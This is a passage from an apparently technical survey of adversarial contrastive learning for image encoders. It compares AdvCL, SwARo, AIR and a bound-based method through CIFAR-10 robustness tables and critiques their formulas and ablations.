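Other corrections give the loss or the attack some information about classes, make features depend less on an image's style, or add terms taken from a bound on downstream robust risk. Most improve accuracy on clean images more clearly than they improve robustness. Where researchers tested the parts of a method separately, the largest gains came from simple changes, such as attacking the whole image instead of a crop.

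### Pseudo-labels in the loss

*A Survey on Data Curation for Visual Contrastive Learning* (2025) describes how false negatives can be removed, turned into positives, or handled by reweighting the loss in non-adversarial training. AdvCL leaves the false negatives in place and adds a classification task. Its paper, *When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?*, argues that features can be stable under a contrastive attack and still separate the classes poorly, because the contrastive task does not require the model to distinguish classes.

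To imitate the later task, AdvCL takes features from a network trained beforehand, groups them with k-means clustering, and uses each image's cluster number c as a pseudo-label. It then minimises

$$L_{\text{con}}(f)+\lambda\,\min_{g}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{CE}\big(g(f(x+\delta)),\,c\big)\Big]$$

where L_con is the contrastive loss under attack, g is a linear classifier, CE is the cross-entropy loss and λ sets the balance. The second term has its own attack. The full method repeats it for 2, 10, 50, 100 and 500 clusters, with a separate classifier for each, and averages the losses.

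This could work because a bound on the robust error rate for clusters also gives one for classes. If each cluster is assigned its most common class, an attacked image gets the wrong class only if g predicts the wrong cluster or the image's class differs from the one assigned to its cluster. The robust error rate on classes is therefore at most the robust error rate on clusters plus m, the share of images whose class differs in this way. Unlike Theorem 8 of Zou and Liu, this bound needs no assumption about how positives arise, but it is useful only if m is small.

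The experimental results fit this argument only loosely. With two clusters and ten equally common classes, m is at least 80%, so the argument guarantees nothing. Yet two clusters raised a linear probe's accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 from 48.89% to 50.09%, and ten clusters raised it to 50.12%. With 500 clusters, accuracy was 49.03%, almost the same as with none. The pseudo-labels may help mainly by adding a second, coarser task under attack, whether or not the clusters resemble the classes.

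Extra data doesn't seem to explain the gain. The full method takes its clusters from a SimCLR network trained on ImageNet, but ten clusters from a SimCLR network trained on CIFAR-10 itself gave 50.10%.

### Attacking the whole image

The AdvCL paper identifies a second, more important fault. RoCL and ACL attack images after cropping and recolouring, but an attacker at test time perturbs the original image. AdvCL therefore keeps the two augmented views clean and attacks the original image as a third view. It adds a fourth view containing only the image's high-frequency part (fine detail such as edges and texture), because attacks tend to concentrate there.

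The table shows how these choices affected the linear probe in 2021, in per cent.

| Version of AdvCL | Clean | PGD, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Two augmented views, each clean and attacked | 74.22 | 43.51 |
| Two clean augmented views and the attacked original | 80.17 | 50.19 |
| The same, plus the high-frequency view (full method) | 80.85 | 50.45 |
| Full method without pseudo-labels | 77.73 | 48.89 |

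Moving the attack to the original image coincides with a gain of 6.7 points, compared with 1.6 for the pseudo-labels and 0.3 for the high-frequency view. This move also reduces the number of attacked views from two to one and shows the encoder an uncropped image, so the position of the attack may not be the only cause. CoreACL, the simple method of Yu and colleagues, also attacks the original image, and it came within a point of AdvCL under PGD even though it uses neither pseudo-labels nor a high-frequency view.

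AdvCL's measured overall advantage also depends on the test attack. Its linear probe beat ACL's by 7.6 points under PGD (50.45% to 42.87%), but by only 3.4 under AutoAttack (42.57% to 39.13%). After full adversarial finetuning, the difference under AutoAttack was half a point. The component tests used only PGD, so it isn't known which component produced the 3.4-point advantage under AutoAttack.

### Choosing a target for the attack

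SwARo, the method of *Adversarial Contrastive Learning by Permuting Cluster Assignments*, uses clusters in the attack instead of the loss. The paper describes the usual label-free attack as untargeted, because it pushes an image away from its positive but not towards any particular class. For InfoNCE this is only partly right, since raising the loss also moves the image towards its most similar negatives. As the earlier analysis of false negatives showed, many of those may belong to the image's own class, in which case the attack doesn't move the image across a class boundary.

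The description fits methods without negatives better. If their loss depends only on the cosine similarity between two views, and the views have identical features, the similarity is at its maximum and its gradient is zero. The first attack step then has no direction unless the attack starts from a random point.

SwARo chooses its directions as follows.

1. Cluster the features of the training images, with 1,000 clusters for CIFAR-10.
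2. Make two views of each image in the batch, and shuffle the second views so that each first view gets a random partner.
3. If the partner is in a different cluster, perturb the first view to lower the contrastive loss of the pair, which pulls it towards the partner. If the partner is in the same cluster, raise the loss instead.
4. Put the original pairs back together and train the encoder on them with the perturbed views in place.

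The clusters hardly influence these choices, which depend almost entirely on the random shuffle. With 1,000 clusters of equal size, a random partner is in the image's own cluster only 0.1% of the time. With ten equal classes, 10% of random partners share the image's class, and choosing targets only from other clusters lowers this to about 9.9%, even if no cluster mixes classes.

This also explains why the number of clusters made little difference in the experiments. With 25 to 10,000 clusters, accuracy under PGD stayed between 36.98% and 38.17%. It was highest with 10,000 clusters, which average only five images each.

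The targeted attack didn't improve robustness to the attack used in training. The 2022 results for a linear probe on CIFAR-10 were as follows, in per cent.

| Method | Clean | PGD, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| RoCL | 83.71 | 40.27 |
| ACL | 80.91 | 41.39 |
| SwARo | 87.38 | 37.33 |

The SwARo paper also varied the share of batches that received the new attack, using RoCL's attack for the rest. Raising the share from 10% to 90% increased clean accuracy from 84.11% to 89.13% and lowered accuracy under PGD from 39.58% to 35.95%. A weaker training attack would have this effect. The new attack may be weaker because it targets a randomly chosen photograph, which may be too far away in feature space for a small perturbation to reach, whereas an untargeted attack can move towards whichever image is closest.

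The paper nevertheless reports that SwARo is more robust than its baselines under other attacks. Under BIM, a close relative of PGD, SwARo kept 45.78% accuracy, ACL 42.35% and RoCL 37.07%, although SwARo was the least robust of the three under PGD. Some of the other measurements can't reflect worst-case attacks. When SwARo used its own attack on 90% of batches, accuracy under an ℓ2 attack rose from 42.02% to 47.86% when the size limit doubled from 0.25 to 0.5. Every perturbation allowed under the smaller limit is also allowed under the larger one, so the second attack must have missed perturbations that the first one found. AutoAttack would be a better test, but the paper doesn't use it.

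### What true labels would add

True labels would remove the errors in the clusters and show how much accurate class information could help. Without training on attacks, labels give no protection against perturbations at the usual size limit. In the SwARo paper's comparison, an encoder trained with supervised contrastive learning but no attacks classified 94.05% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly and 0.08% under PGD, which was no better than SimCLR. *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective* (2023), however, concludes that labels make contrastive learning more robust. Both results can hold if the benefit appears only under weaker attacks, as it did in the experiments of Gupta and colleagues.

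Labels could still help when combined with attacks in training. Tran and colleagues describe earlier supervised work by Anh Bui and colleagues that aligned features using both class labels and whether each image was clean or attacked. In the AdvCL paper, an encoder from ordinary supervised adversarial training reached 42.22% accuracy under AutoAttack with a linear probe, slightly below AdvCL's 42.57%. But supervised adversarial training uses a different loss, so this comparison doesn't show what AdvCL would gain from using the true classes instead of its clusters.

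### Making features independent of style

Xu and colleagues begin with a causal model instead of classes. An image has content, which determines its label, and style, such as colour or framing, which doesn't. Content and style are independent, and augmentation changes only the style. The attacked copy depends on the image and the encoder's weights. Since the true label is unknown, they use a finer proxy label, such as "hatchback" instead of "car".

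If this model is right, changing the style shouldn't change the predicted proxy label, even when the prediction passes through an attacked copy. Xu and colleagues point out that earlier work enforced this only for clean images. Their adversarial invariant regularization (AIR) extends it to attacked ones. For image x_i, let x_i^u be its augmented view number u and x̃_i^u the attacked copy of that view. Within a batch, they calculate

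$$p_u(i)=\frac{e^{s(x_i,\tilde x_i^u)/t}}{\sum_j e^{s(x_j,\tilde x_j^u)/t}},\qquad r_u(i)=\frac{e^{s(\tilde x_i^u,x_i^u)/t}}{\sum_j e^{s(\tilde x_j^u,x_j^u)/t}}$$

The first quantity compares the original image with the attacked copy, and the second compares the attacked copy with the view it came from. The regulariser penalises differences between the two augmentations:

$$L_{\text{AIR}}=\sum_i p_1(i)\,r_1(i)\,\log\frac{p_1(i)\,r_1(i)}{p_2(i)\,r_2(i)}$$

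The training objective adds this and the older clean version to the ACL loss, each with weight 0.5.

As printed, the formula is weaker than the causal condition. Each denominator sums over images matched with their own copies, so p_u(i) is image i's share of the batch, not the probability of a label. Suppose a batch of two images has similarities 0.9 and 0.7 under one augmentation and 0.5 and 0.3 under the other. Both augmentations give the same shares, because the shares depend only on the difference between the similarities, which is 0.2 in each case. The penalty therefore doesn't reflect that the second augmentation makes features far less stable.

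Xu and colleagues state in Proposition 3 that AIR implicitly makes p and r each independent of style, but the formula contains only their product. Suppose there are two images, with p₁ = (0.6, 0.4) and r₁ = (0.4, 0.6) under the first augmentation, and the two vectors are swapped under the second. All the products equal 0.24, so the penalty is zero although both p and r have changed. The penalty can even be negative, because the products don't add up to 1. If all the shares under the second augmentation are 0.5 instead, its products are 0.25 and the penalty is about −0.02, lower than for a perfect match.

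Proposition 4 is the claim that invariance carries over to downstream tasks. Each downstream class is a union of proxy labels, so its probability is the sum of theirs. If a change of style leaves every proxy probability unchanged, it leaves the sum unchanged too. That part is sound, but the proposition also extends the result from the training attack to the downstream attack, provided both stay in the same ε-ball. This would require invariance throughout the ball, while AIR measures it only at the copies the training attack finds.

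Invariance to style also doesn't imply robustness. An encoder that maps all images to one point is invariant to style but can't separate the classes, so the contrastive loss still has to train the encoder to separate them and to resist the attack.

### Does invariance explain the gains?

Xu and colleagues added AIR to ACL and to DynACL, Luo and colleagues' method of gradually weakening the augmentation during training. Tran and colleagues later ran the same four combinations. The table gives the percentage accuracy of a linear probe on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack.

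| Method | Xu and colleagues, 2023 | Tran and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| ACL | 37.39 | 34.40 |
| ACL with AIR | 38.89 | 33.90 |
| DynACL | 45.05 | 42.13 |
| DynACL with AIR | 45.17 | 42.43 |

The gain of 1.5 points for ACL became a loss of half a point, and the gain for DynACL is small in both papers. Xu and colleagues report standard deviations below 0.1 for these results, but they calculated them by training the classifier three times on the same encoder, so the deviations don't include differences between encoders trained from different random starts. Xu and colleagues also downloaded the baseline encoders instead of training them alongside their own.

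AIR did better when the dataset changed. For ACL encoders trained on CIFAR-10 and evaluated with linear probes on STL-10, AIR raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 25.41% to 28.00% and clean accuracy from 56.53% to 61.91%. Less dependence on style could plausibly help with new photographs.

A more direct test of style-independence uses CIFAR-10-C, which contains test images altered by 15 common corruptions such as blur and noise. If AIR made features less dependent on style, accuracy should fall less when images are corrupted. Between clean images and the most severe corruptions, the linear probe's accuracy fell by 15.5 points with ACL alone and 15.8 points with ACL plus AIR. For DynACL, adding AIR increased the drop from 12.9 to 14.8 points. AIR raised accuracy on corrupted images, as Xu and colleagues say, but it raised clean accuracy slightly more.

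Another, simpler possible explanation is that AIR compares each attacked copy with the original, unaugmented image, which ACL's loss never uses. The largest gain in the AdvCL experiments coincided with adding the original image to training. Adding it to ACL as an ordinary extra view, without the regulariser, would separate the two explanations.

### Terms taken from a bound

Tran and colleagues base their correction on their own upper bounds on downstream robust risk, which combine contrastive losses with a measure of how far an attack can shift the distribution of features. They keep a contrastive loss on clean images and apply sharpness-aware minimisation to it, to search for weights where the loss stays low even after a small, harmful change to the weights. They also train a discriminator, a small network, to distinguish attacked features from clean ones, while training the encoder to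 make them indistinguishable.

On CIFAR-10, their linear probe reached 38.60% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 34.23% for RoCL. Tests of the individual components under PGD, also reported in per cent, show which ones produced the improvement.

| Training | Clean | PGD, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| RoCL | 76.35 | 38.52 |
| Clean and attacked contrastive losses | 84.44 | 40.91 |
| With sharpness-aware minimisation | 84.74 | 41.04 |
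| With the discriminator | 84.41 | 41.51 |
| With both | 85.08 | 41.69 |

About three quarters of the robust gain over RoCL, and nearly all of the clean gain, was present before either new component was added. The discriminator adds 0.6 points. Sharpness-aware minimisation adds 0.1 and requires a second gradient calculation for the clean loss. These are single figures without error bars, so a difference of 0.1 means little. The bound supports keeping a clean loss, but ACL already had one in 2020.

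The consistency of the results is better evidence. Adding the full method to AdvCL, ACL, DynACL and the two AIR versions raised the linear probe's accuracy under AutoAttack in all five cases, by 0.5 to 1.4 points. The gains are small, but chance variation between runs would be unlikely to produce a gain in all five.

### Numbers that don't match across papers

Tran and colleagues' results also show that comparing accuracies from different papers is misleading. Three papers tested AdvCL and RoCL on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 encoder, a linear probe and 20-step PGD at 8/255. All figures are percentages.

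| Source | AdvCL, clean | AdvCL, PGD | RoCL, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| *When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?* | 80.85 | 50.45 | 39.54 |
| Yu and colleagues | 81.35 | 51.00 | 38.98 |
| Tran and colleagues | 86.53 | 43.55 | 38.52 |

AdvCL's accuracy under PGD differs by up to 7.5 points between papers, more than the gain from almost any correction. The test attacks are nominally the same, so the difference probably comes from training. Tran and colleagues' AdvCL is five points more accurate on clean images but less robust, which suggests a different balance between clean accuracy and robustness, not just a failed run. Training length may also matter, since Yu and colleagues deliberately used a shorter run.

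Comparing figures across papers can reverse a conclusion. Tran and colleagues' correction raised AdvCL's accuracy under PGD from 43.55% to 44.95%. Yu and colleagues report 51.00% for unmodified AdvCL, and against that baseline the same correction would appear to lower accuracy by six points.

Comparisons within one paper avoid this error but still depend on how well its researchers trained the baseline. AdvCL's lead over RoCL under PGD is 10.9 points in the first paper, 12.0 in the second and 5.0 in the third.
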